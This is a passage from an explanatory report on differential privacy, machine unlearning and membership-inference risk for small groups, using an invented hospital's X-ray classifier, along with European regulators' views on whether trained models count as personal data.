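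The advantage of starting from a network trained on X-rays is probably somewhat overstated, because that network had already learned the same five findings and used a different learning rate. The advantage also disappeared in one test on intensive-care patients from a hospital outside the training data. The comparison covers only age and sex because the curated lists for the five datasets did not record race.

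### Protecting a record or a patient

Both chest X-ray studies by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues apply the privacy guarantee to individual X-rays rather than to patients. The 193,311 Aachen images came from 45,016 people, an average of 4.3 each. As with Knolle and colleagues' private models, patients with several records have weaker protection. In the worst case, an ε of 1 per X-ray becomes an ε of 4 for a patient with four X-rays, so that patient's data could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of about e⁴, or 55.

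To protect patients, the training program would have to pick random patients instead of random X-rays and clip the combined gradient of all of a patient's images. Someone with ten X-rays could then influence the classifier no more than someone with one. In the simplified formula, n_g would be the number of patients, so the signal in the Aachen data could fall by a factor of up to 4.3 at the same ε. Groups whose members have many X-rays each, such as people with chronic illnesses, would probably lose the most signal. The 2026 team left patient-level protection to future work, partly because their software clips single images and one dataset doesn't identify patients.

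*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under this guarantee, repeated sequences count as separate records, and a long document can fill several sequences. A person who appears in many documents therefore has weaker protection than an ε of 2 would suggest.

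### Cases that appear only once

Group B as a whole loses accuracy because of the training method, and a better method can recover much of it. For a patient whose condition appears only once in the data, the privacy guarantee itself is the obstacle. According to Feldman's long-tail theory, a model can be right about such a condition only if that one record changes its answer, and differential privacy limits how much one record can change that answer.

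Ignoring δ, the definition of differential privacy caps Feldman's memorization score for any example at

mem ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The cap is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and above 0.999 at ε = 8. It is 0.5 at ε = 1.1, and in Feldman's comparison of two groups, a cap of 0.5 reduced accuracy more for the smaller group.

Suppose a classifier trained without a certain patient is right about her X-ray 20% of the time, and ordinary training with her record raises that to 95%. At ε = 1, private training with her record can raise it from 20% to at most 54%. If two patients have the same condition, the limit is 89%, and if three do, it is 96%. So the guarantee allows a classifier to learn a condition from a few patients, but in practice the noise added in private training usually means that many more are needed.

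Language models trained with differential privacy can be less accurate on rare facts. VaultGemma, which was trained this way, answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with ordinary models from about five years earlier. However, when they prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorized text, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

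Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, further trained a 6-billion-parameter model on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for the model to have seen. They asked it to write articles on those topics and checked each factual claim against the originals. Before the extra training, 32.9% of claims were correct. Ordinary training raised this to 37.7%, private training at ε = 16 raised it to 33.8%, and private training at ε = 8 gave 31.6%, no better than before. The private models made false claims about what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. In a separate test that controlled how often each fact appeared, a private model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times. Under stricter privacy guarantees, it did not learn facts even at the highest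 frequencies tested.

Pre-training can teach a model some of what it can't learn from private training. If the hospital's classifier starts from a network that has already seen a rare condition in Boston patients, it may recognize the condition without depending on the hospital's single case. But the privacy guarantee covers only the hospital's patients, and the network may have memorized data from the Boston patients. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues extended the guarantee to the Boston X-rays, the worst subgroup's AUC at the strict setting fell from 0.782 to 0.697, a larger drop than the average for all patients.

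## Can a person's data be removed from a trained model, and what does removal do to their group?

Differential privacy limits in advance how much a model can retain about any one patient. If the invented hospital trained its classifier without it, the parameters may retain information about a group B patient who asks for erasure. Machine unlearning methods aim to make a trained model behave as if its developer had never used certain data. If the model is small, the hospital can retrain it without that patient's data. But removing people from a small group tends to make the classifier less accurate for the remaining members, and it can make them easier to detect.

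### What deleting a record leaves undone

Deleting a patient's X-ray from the hospital's storage does not change the classifier's parameters. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why nobody can simply subtract her contribution. Training takes many small steps, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. Once her X-ray has shifted the parameters, every later step depends on that shift, including steps that use only other patients' images. Training also picks records at random, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters.

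For this reason, the goal can't be to restore one particular set of parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues instead compare the models that two procedures could produce. A method unlearns a record if, for any set S of possible models,

Pr[model after unlearning ∈ S] = Pr[model trained without the record ∈ S]

Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard, because it still allows each record a small influence. Meeting it would take an epsilon of 0, and then the model couldn't learn anything from anyone.

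Under this definition, nobody can prove unlearning by inspecting the finished classifier, since training with or without the patient's data could have produced the same parameters. The proof has to come from the procedure that produced them, and Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that authorities could audit the developer's training code.

### Retraining from scratch

The simplest method is to delete the record from the training data, discard the model and train a new one. This satisfies the definition automatically. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. A developer could save money by handling many requests in one retraining run, within the legal deadline. California, for example, gives businesses 45 days to respond, extendable to 90.

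The computation needed for retraining is a much smaller problem for a diagnostic classifier. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, trained image networks on about 25,000 tiny photographs, using 16 seconds of graphics-processor time per network. X-rays are larger, but the hospital could probably retrain a small classifier on 10,000 of them within hours.

Retraining removes only the records that the developer finds. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for the removal of their photographs, which might include family pictures and pictures that show them in the background. Hospitals file X-rays by patient, so a patient's images are easier to find. But if a hospital built its classifier from a network that another institution trained on the same patient's images, retraining the classifier doesn't change that network. Retraining also doesn't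 affect copies of the old classifier that outsiders have already downloaded.

### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) that reduces how much training a developer has to repeat to remove someone's data. The hospital would randomly divide its 10,000 patients into, say, 20 shards of 500 and train a model on each one independently. The 20 models would diagnose new patients by majority vote. If a patient asked for erasure, the hospital would retrain only the model for her shard.

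The hospital could reduce the work a little further by dividing each shard into slices. It would start training with one slice and add the others one by one, saving the parameters before each addition. It could then restart from the version saved before the patient's slice was added. With R slices, a single request requires on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the work of retraining the shard, so slicing saves at most a third of that work.

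Sharding saves less when many requests arrive together. If K patients from random shards ask at once, the expected number of records to retrain on is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

where N is the number of patients and S is the number of shards. The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a shard contains none of the K patients.

| Requests handled together | Records to retrain on with 20 shards | Records to retrain on without shards |
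|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 9,999 |
| 10 | about 4,000 | 9,990 |
| 50 | about 9,180 | 9,950 |

With 50 requests handled together, about 18 of the 20 shards would need retraining, so the saving would almost disappear. Bourtoule and colleagues put the practical limit at about three requests per shard, or 60 here. Handling the 50 requests one at a time would be worse, requiring retraining on about 24,900 records in total, or about two and a half full runs.

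Sharding reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. On 250,000 shopping records with 20 shards, retraining after 8 requests was 4.63 times as fast as starting from scratch, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, retraining after 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose true class was among the network's five best guesses fell by 19 points. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of examples of each class in each shard. When they started from a network already trained on ImageNet and used 10 shards of another dataset, ordinary accuracy fell by only about 4 points.

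### Sharding and small groups

Sharding spreads a small group's few examples thinly. Each of the hospital's 20 models would train on about 10 group B patients, of whom about 2 would be ill. By chance, two or three of the models would probably train on no ill group B patients.

Sharding hurts accuracy most on conditions that appear only once in the training data. If one group B patient has a rare disease, only one of the 20 models trains on her X-ray. Even if that model memorizes her diagnosis, the other 19 can outvote it when a similar patient arrives. Sharding therefore discards much of the memorization that is useful according to Feldman's long-tail theory.

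*Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) describes a related problem with text. It tested a version of SISA with 5 shards and 16 slices on small portions of several datasets. This version performed worse than it did on the full data and much worse than an ordinary language model, probably because each model trains on its first slices several times before the rest are added, and so overfits them.

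*Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that Koch and Soll (2023) demonstrated that SISA is incompatible with fairness. A university lecture on a medical imaging case study, *Intelligent techniques Lecture12*, says that performance on rare classes drops significantly however the developer slices the data, and that the standard remedies for unbalanced data don't transfer. Both sources are brief summaries, and the lecture concerns rare answers, such as uncommon diagnoses, rather than demographic groups. But the explanation, too few examples per shard, applies to both rare answers and demographic groups.

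A hospital could reduce retraining by putting the people most likely to request erasure in the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this for three countries with different request rates. Grouping people this way reduced the expected amount of retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warn that people whom a model serves badly may be more likely to withdraw, so grouping them could make predictions less fair. If the hospital put all 200 group B patients in one shard, 50 requests from the group would require retraining on only 450 records. But then only one of the 20 models would learn from group B's records, and the other 19 would outvote it.

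### Subtracting a record's influence

A cheaper approach adjusts the trained parameters directly. Influence functions, the tool that helped explain why small groups are more exposed, also suggest how to remove a record:

θ⁻ = θ* + H⁻¹Δ

Here θ* denotes the trained parameters, θ⁻ the updated parameters, and Δ the deleted record's pull on the parameters. H again measures the resistance of the other records, but summed rather than averaged.

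The update would be exact only if the error curve were quadratic, so some of the patient's influence remains. To hide it, the developer adds random noise to the training objective. The guarantee then has the same form as differential privacy, but it compares the updated model with one retrained without the patient's data. The proofs cover simple models such as logistic regression, but not whole neural networks. A hospital could still use the method on a network's last layer if the earlier layers were trained on someone else's data and kept fixed.

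Fairness constraints make this subtraction harder. Ordinary unlearning methods assume that the training objective is a sum with a separate term for each patient, so removing a patient removes one term. Oesterling and colleagues studied a penalty that compares the score of every group A patient with that of every group B patient who has the same diagnosis, averages the differences and squares the result. Each ill patient in group B is therefore compared with every ill patient in group A. Deleting one of these group B patients changes all her comparisons, and an ordinary update would leave traces of her in them.

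Oesterling and colleagues solve this by rewriting the squared average as one long sum and subtracting every term that involves the deleted person. They report that the method closely matched retraining in accuracy and fairness on several real datasets, whether they deleted people at random, from the minority or from the majority. The method covers simple linear models that give yes-or-no answers, with two groups.

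The theory suggests that small groups need more noise. The limit that Oesterling and colleagues prove on what the update leaves behind is

leftover ≤ ψ/(λ²(n − 1)) × (2g + ‖θ*‖ × 8(n − 1)/n_g²)²

where n is the number of patients, n_g is the size of the deleted patient's group, g is the largest possible pull of one record, and ψ and λ are constants of the training objective. For the invented hospital, the fraction 8(n − 1)/n_g² is about 0.0008 for a group A patient and 2.0 for a group B patient. If g and ‖θ*‖ are both 1, the limit is four times as high for group B. The noise has to grow with the limit, and the hospital must add it during the original training, before it knows who will ask for erasure. Protecting group B would then cost everyone some accuracy. This is a worst-case limit, though, and the real leftovers may be much smaller.

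### Suppressing content in language models

Language model developers seldom retrain a model to fulfill a data deletion request. Most methods called "unlearning" instead make certain outputs less likely. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and distinguish it from removal, which takes data out of the training set.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) compared several methods for removing data from a trained language model in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*. The best known, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its error on the texts to be removed. Another trains the model to continue those texts with random words. SCRUB keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones on the remaining texts and pushes them away from the original ones on the deleted texts. Developers can also retrain only the last few layers on the remaining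 data.

These methods can damage the rest of the model. The gradient ascent and random-word methods were unstable, and in some tests two passes over the deleted texts were enough to ruin the model. Developers can avoid this by filtering the model's outputs instead, but then the information stays in the parameters. Bogen and colleagues note that the operator may also have to keep the information the filter is meant to block. For example, a hospital that promised never to reveal a patient's name would need to store the name to recognize it.

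### How tests of unlearning mislead

Researchers usually test unlearning by comparing the updated model with one retrained without the deleted records. If the method worked, both models should be about equally accurate on those records, and a membership inference attack should work equally well against both.

Even completely removing a person's data from a model may not give them what they wanted. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who retrains a model without one person's data but keeps data about similar people. A user who enters that person's address and demographic details could still get a correct guess about their health.

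Chance also affects the results, because retraining gives a different model every time and most requests concern few records. *RULER* (2026) repeated its tests on ten datasets with five different choices of which records to delete. With 1,000 or more deleted records, one of its scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.015 across those choices. With 12 or fewer, the range that includes a single patient's request, the standard deviation was typically 0.112.

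Most tests also delete records at random, so they rarely include unusual ones. Wei and colleagues measured how much this matters using emails from the energy company Enron, many of which contain phone numbers. Houston's area code appeared 135,307 times in the data and Allentown's once. They trained GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and then tried to remove 100 of them from the model. In one version, they picked the 100 at random. In another, they used the same emails but replaced each area code with the rarest one. In a third, they picked emails that already contained rare area codes.

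They measured leakage as

(AUC of the attack on the updated model − AUC on the retrained model) / AUC on the retrained model

so that 0 means the attack can't tell the two apart. The table shows results for an attack based on the words to which the model gives the lowest probability.

| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Emails with rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
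| Random words | 0.258 | 0.401 | 0.447 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Retraining the last layers | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 |

In most cases, leakage was at least 20% higher for the rare records than for random ones. Changing only the area code raised it. SCRUB had almost no effect in any column, though Wei and colleagues limited every method to roughly 2% of the computation used in the original training.

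The rare records ended up more exposed after unlearning largely because they started out more exposed. Training on random words reduced leakage by about 15% for both random and rare emails, and gradient ascent reduced it more for the rare ones. The pattern was less regular in a larger model, Llama 2, where gradient ascent overshot so far that the attack did much worse than on the retrained model, a difference an outsider can also detect. The "minorities" here are rare area codes, which stand in for small groups of people.

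Updating a model to delete a person's data can also reveal who requested the deletion. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) studied an attacker who compares a model's outputs before and after a deletion, as an attacker could also do with a fairness correction. The attack was weaker against SISA with five shards, probably because averaging the shards' models dilutes the influence of any one record.

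### When the requests come from one group

*Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which wealthier and more educated people were more likely to ask for their data to be erased. De Min's team tested the extreme case, in which every request comes from the same group. They trained networks on photographs, deleted half of one group's images, and measured accuracy on new images of that group.

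| Group and task | Before deletion | Retrained without the deleted images | Retrained with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (hair color) | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Waterbirds on land (type of bird) | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Black people aged 20 to 29 (age) | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% |

Retraining, the most reliable way to remove data, lowered accuracy on the groups by 6 to 13 points. Overall accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, so a hospital that checked only the average could miss the harm. The effect depended heavily on the group's starting size. Deleting 90% of the blond men, who made up 0.8% of the photographs, lowered accuracy on them by about 20 points, while deleting 90% of the non-blond women, who made up 44%, had only a mild effect.

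Reweighting in this experiment means showing the network the group's remaining members more often, so that the group keeps its original share of the training examples. It recovered nearly all the lost accuracy for two groups but less than a third for waterbirds on land, which had only about 50 photographs before deletion. De Min and colleagues think the network overfitted the few that were left. With group-robust training, which they also tried, accuracy rose to 63.1% for blond men and 83.1% for waterbirds on land, but for Black people in their twenties it was 57.4%, lower than after plain retraining.

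The results also indicate that the network had memorized many photographs in the tiny waterbird group but few, if any, in the much larger group of blond men. It was right on 84.5% of the waterbird photographs that De Min and colleagues later deleted, but on only 56.6% of new ones. After retraining without the deleted photographs, it was right on 52.4% of them. For blond men, it was right on 41.9% of the deleted photographs before retraining and 31.3% after, compared with 40.6% of new photographs at the start.

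De Min and colleagues also developed a faster method that updates the network without full retraining, and it came within about 4 points of reweighted retraining for every group. Both methods need a group label for each training image, so the hospital would have to keep using the remaining patients' group labels to make up for the patients who left.

### What removal does to the people who stay

Carlini and colleagues tested whether removing the most exposed examples from a training set improves privacy. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of the data and measured how easily the likelihood-ratio attack could detect that each photograph had been used in training. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed photographs and repeated the procedure.

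Before the deletion, the attack identified 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Among the 45,000 photographs that remained, it had identified only 0.1%, so the researchers expected about that rate after retraining. Instead, it identified 0.6%, about six times the expected rate. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records exposes another that had been safe.

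Deleting 5,000 random photographs instead left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. Measurement noise was negligible. Adding 5,000 unrelated, mislabeled photographs in place of the deleted ones did not bring back the protection, so the network had not simply freed up room to memorize other images.

The cause seems to be the loss of similar examples. Carlini and colleagues looked at ten photographs that had become much more exposed. Deleting all 5,000 photographs had raised the attacker's advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Deleting only the 25 photographs that mattered most to each one produced more than half of that increase. For ten randomly chosen photographs, the same procedure raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42. A few similar examples can therefore hide an unusual one, which becomes an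 outlier once they are deleted.

This matters most for small groups whose records look different from everyone else's. A group B patient's closest matches are then mostly other group B patients, and she has fewer of them. Carlini and colleagues did not test demographic groups, but their result implies that erasing one patient's data can reduce another's privacy. They also point out that an attacker could get particular records deleted to expose a chosen target.

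Removal also limits the value of a privacy audit, which applies only to the exact data the audited model was trained on. A patient who learned that she was safe might be exposed a month later because others left. If the hospital published the audit and the most exposed patients responded by withdrawing, SISA's guarantee would no longer hold either. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee covers only requests that don't depend on the published models. When requests do depend on them, who leaves depends partly on which shard each patient was in, so the remaining shards no longer look like a fresh random split. The paper proposes a modified version that draws each shard independently.

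### When 50 of 200 patients leave

Suppose that after a news story about a data leak, 50 of the 200 group B patients ask the hypothetical hospital to erase their data. This number is deliberately high, since Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that requests usually amount to about one in a million records. The hospital deletes the 50 records and retrains the classifier from scratch on the other 9,950 patients, because SISA would save only about 8% of the work. The hospital's classifier no longer reflects the deleted records, but any old copies that outsiders have kept still do.

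Group B now has 150 patients, about 30 of them ill. Suppose that half of the classifier's original 20% error on group B came from having too few examples, and that this part is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, as in the earlier example. Removing the data as the patients asked would then raise this part of the error from 10 percentage points to about 11.5, and the gap between the groups would also widen from 10 points to about 11.5.

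The remaining 150 people also become easier to detect. If group B behaves like a class in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments, an attacker's advantage against the average member, at a false positive rate of 10%, rises from 15.0 to about 17.4 percentage points. The expected number of people identified beyond chance falls from 30 to 26 across the whole group, because 50 people are no longer at risk, but it rises from about 22 to 26 among the 150 who stayed.

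These averages assume that the 50 leave at random and that no patient's exposure depends on whether one particular other patient stays. Suppose that two group B patients are the only people in the data with a rare disease. There is a 38% chance that exactly one of them is among the 50. The other is then the only example of the disease, so the classifier can recognize future cases only by memorizing her data, which puts her privacy at risk.

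The hospital could increase the weight of the remaining 150 patients by a third to restore group B's share of the training data. This might recover some accuracy, but it adds no new information and could make some of those patients easier to detect. Recruiting 50 new group B patients would restore accuracy and average protection, but it would put 50 more people's data into the model.

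## Do regulators treat a trained model as personal data?

When 50 group B patients asked the invented hospital to erase their data, it retrained its classifier without those records. Whether the law required the retraining depends on whether the old classifier counted as personal data. Most European regulators who have addressed the question say that some trained models count as personal data and others don't, so an authority has to examine each one. Hamburg's data-protection authority disagrees about language models, which in its view never store personal data. In the United States, California's privacy law lists AI systems among the forms that personal information can take, and the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models without deciding whether the models were personal data.

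### What depends on the answer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, covers any use of personal data, including storage. It applies when the hospital trains its classifier on patients' X-rays and when it runs the classifier on a new patient. The dispute is about whether the model's parameters are themselves personal data.

If the parameters are personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for keeping them. Many developers rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to have a lawful and specific interest, show that no less intrusive method would serve it, and show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Health data also needs one of the exemptions for special category data. Data minimization would also apply to the model, so the hospital would have to justify using one that retains so much about its patients.

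If the parameters are personal data, a patient could ask what the model holds about her, have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, have her data erased, for example if the hospital relied on her consent and she withdrew it. Another clinic that received a copy of the classifier could take on similar duties. If the parameters are anonymous, the patient can still have her X-ray deleted from storage, but the hospital doesn't have to change the classifier.

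These rights are hard to apply to a model because nobody can look up a patient in its parameters. In *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, the French data protection authority says that people's rights extend to models that aren't anonymous, but acknowledges the practical difficulties.

### Where the argument began

*Algorithms that Remember* (2018), by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards, makes the case for treating some models as personal data. Lawyers had traditionally regarded models as intellectual property and data-protection law as a matter for the training data. The paper points to two attacks from security research, membership inference and model inversion. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out facts about people in its training data. The paper argues that if attackers can get from a model back to those people, the law might class the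 model as personal data. It also explores which rights would follow and how useful they would be.

### Hamburg: language models store no personal data

The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts the opposing argument with how language models process text. A program splits the text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's parameters describe how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. They make "ller" likely to follow "Mü", but the full name isn't stored anywhere.

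The Hamburg DPA argues that tokens and the relationships between them differ from information that the EU's Court of Justice has classed as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. In its view, such information points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, while tokens and their relationships only reflect patterns in language. The Danish authority reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

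Researchers have extracted personal details from language models. The Hamburg DPA responds that a model can produce a correct detail by coincidence, and that ruling this out requires the original training data, which developers rarely publish. The Court of Justice disregards methods of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the authority thinks extraction attacks may be both illegal and disproportionate. It also discounts membership inference attacks because they show only how likely it is that certain data were used in training.

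It follows that an organization can store a language model without any duty under data-protection law, and that people can assert their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model. It also follows that if a developer trained a model illegally, another organization may still use it lawfully, although training itself remains subject to the law.

The argument about tokens doesn't apply to the hospital's classifier, which processes pixels. The comparison with a statistical report might apply, but it assumes that a model holds only general patterns, and Feldman and Zhang's experiments show that networks also memorize individual images. The argument about effort is also weaker now, because Knolle and colleagues' attack on public chest X-ray models ran on an ordinary computer. The attack needed the targeted person's record, but not the rest of the training data.

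The Hamburg paper was controversial from the start, and Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that it had intensified an international debate. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models store certain facts, including personal data, and that larger models memorize more. Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

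### The European Data Protection Board: case by case

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In September 2024, the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National authorities must take the opinion into account when they investigate a model.

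The EDPB reasons that information can relate to a person even when its format hides the connection. Training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, and someone may be able to extract it. This reasoning contradicts Hamburg's view that the parameters are too abstract to be personal data.

Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

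- that someone could extract personal data about the training individuals directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning for every person in the training data. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on their cost, the time they take, the available technology and what else an attacker could find out. Possible attackers include people who were never supposed to have the model. Some models fail this test automatically, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

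The opinion also lists evidence that a developer can offer:

- **Design:** how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed or disguised personal data before training, whether it limited overfitting or used differential privacy, and whether it restricted the model's outputs.
- **Analysis:** audits and code reviews confirming that the developer built the model as planned.
- **Attack tests:** results for membership inference, extraction, reconstruction and similar attacks.
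- **Documentation:** risk assessments, test reports and the ratio of training data to parameters.

None of these is conclusive. A model that resists one known attack may not resist others. The developer must also demonstrate compliance. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of that duty, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

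The hospital would start with a weak case that its classifier is anonymous, because the model has more than 100 parameters for every training patient and the hospital trained it without differential privacy. However, the EDPB accepts that an authority may require less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

### What the opinion doesn't cover

The EDPB explicitly left special category data out of its analysis, although almost everything in the hospital's dataset is health data. It noted that the GDPR prohibits using such data unless an exemption applies, and cited a 2023 judgment against Meta. In that case, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers a whole dataset if an organization collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them. Since nobody can separate the sensitive parts of a model's parameters from the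 rest, the same reasoning might make a whole model special category data, though the opinion doesn't address this.

Legitimate interest, which the opinion discusses at length, is therefore not enough for the hospital. Even if the hospital's interest in a better classifier outweighed the risk to patients, it would still need an exemption for health data. The GDPR and the EU's AI Act have separate rules on using such data to correct bias. The EDPB does say that developers can process ordinary personal data to avoid bias if they state that purpose clearly and couldn't achieve it with synthetic or anonymous data.

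### French guidance: rare records are a warning sign

CNIL turned the opinion into a procedure in guidance dated July 22, 2025 (Bouguettaya, *France*). It published the English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, in January 2026. A developer first looks for signs that its model has memorized information about people. If the developer finds any, it usually has to attack its own model, starting with the easiest attacks.

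CNIL's signs that a model may have memorized personal data include duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting and the absence of differential privacy. Another is training data that includes rare records or people with characteristics uncommon in that data, because models tend to memorize these first. In one of CNIL's examples, a developer trains a model on patients' locations, medical histories and habits to predict lung cancer. Few patients come from certain areas, so an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of them has cancer. CNIL considers such rare cases sufficient to require an attack test.

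CNIL suggests that developers reduce the risk by removing rare records or merging them into broader categories. If Feldman's long-tail theory is right, following that advice could widen the gap between groups at the invented hospital. Removing exposed records may also fail to make the rest anonymous, because it can expose others, which is known as the privacy onion effect.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and restrict access to it. CNIL accepts that use of a system containing the model may fall outside the GDPR even though the model does not. For this to apply, users must be unable to reach or copy the model, and attacks on the system must have an insignificant chance of success. The hospital could let doctors submit X-rays and receive only "ill" or "healthy", though the doctors may need the confidence score. Limiting the output this way would not change the GDPR status of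 the model file on the hospital's server.

The analysis can also become outdated as attacks improve, so CNIL recommends repeating it. A successful extraction of personal data may count as a data breach, which the developer must report within 72 hours if it is likely to put people at risk. In serious cases, CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. A developer that tested properly and responded well to an unforeseeable attack may not be held liable.

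### UK guidance: some models contain records by design

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has long held that models can contain personal data. Its guidance on AI distinguishes between models that leak training data by accident and models that contain training records by design. A support vector machine, for example, classifies new cases using the training records nearest the boundary between two answers, so it has to keep those records. If the hospital used one, the model's parameters would include the X-rays of some of its hardest cases, or features computed from those X-rays.

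In its December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, the office said that generative models can have data-protection implications of their own. It said they may embed training data in a retrievable form, but that more research is needed to understand when this happens.

### Personal for one organization, anonymous for another

On September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between the EU's data-protection supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks. The Board had collected comments from people affected by a bank's failure and passed them to a consulting firm under codes instead of names. The Court held that the same information can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. It also held that the Board should have told people about the recipient, because the data were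 personal for the Board when it collected them.

The EDPB's July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, applies this approach generally, including to AI models. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), anonymity under the draft depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. The EDPB set October 30, 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

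The hospital's classifier could therefore be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for a small clinic that uses it under strict conditions. But according to the EDPB, the classifier is personal data for the clinic too if the clinic is likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify patients. A contract that forbids attacks can support technical protection but doesn't count as a legal prohibition. For a model that anyone can download, the test is whether anyone could realistically identify a patient.

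Courts also disagree about whether a model's parameters can contain its training data, as two copyright rulings of November 2025 show. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that the company's language models contained song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it didn't store them. The two judgments concern different models and different countries' copyright laws, and neither decides what counts as personal data.

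### A model that is safe on average but exposes a few patients

Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person, so a low average risk isn't enough for models like those in Knolle and colleagues' audit. The EDPB's draft guidelines apply the same test to datasets, though they don't require equal protection for everyone. If a dataset mixes anonymous and personal records and the holder doesn't treat them separately, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data. The hospital can't separate the parameters that hold traces of one patient from the rest, so a few exposed patients could bring the whole classifier under the GDPR.

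It is less clear how exposed a patient has to be. The group B patient described earlier has an individual AUC of 0.94, and a patient with a typical X-ray has 0.57. The table shows what an attacker would learn if they set the cutoff to flag 1% of non-members and initially thought there was a 10% chance that the person was in the training data. The last column gives the limit that differential privacy at ε = 1 puts on any attack if the guarantee covers whole patients.

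| | Typical patient | Group B patient | Any patient, at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack flags a training patient | 2% | 46% | at most 2.7% |
| Attacker's belief after a flag | 18% | 84% | at most 23% |

These figures assume that the attacker knows how similar models behave with and without each patient, which outsiders will rarely know so precisely. The opinion sets no threshold above which a likelihood stops being insignificant. The test in the EDPB's draft is only whether a result is accurate and certain enough for someone to tell a person apart from others and treat them differently. A belief of 84% might meet that standard, but 18% probably would not.

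The draft guidelines also contain an exception that the hospital might invoke. The EDPB doesn't regard an attack as effective if it reveals the salary of one employee out of many but the attacker can't tell whose salary it got right. Membership inference rarely fits this exception, because an attacker who flags very few people can know that most of the flags are right.

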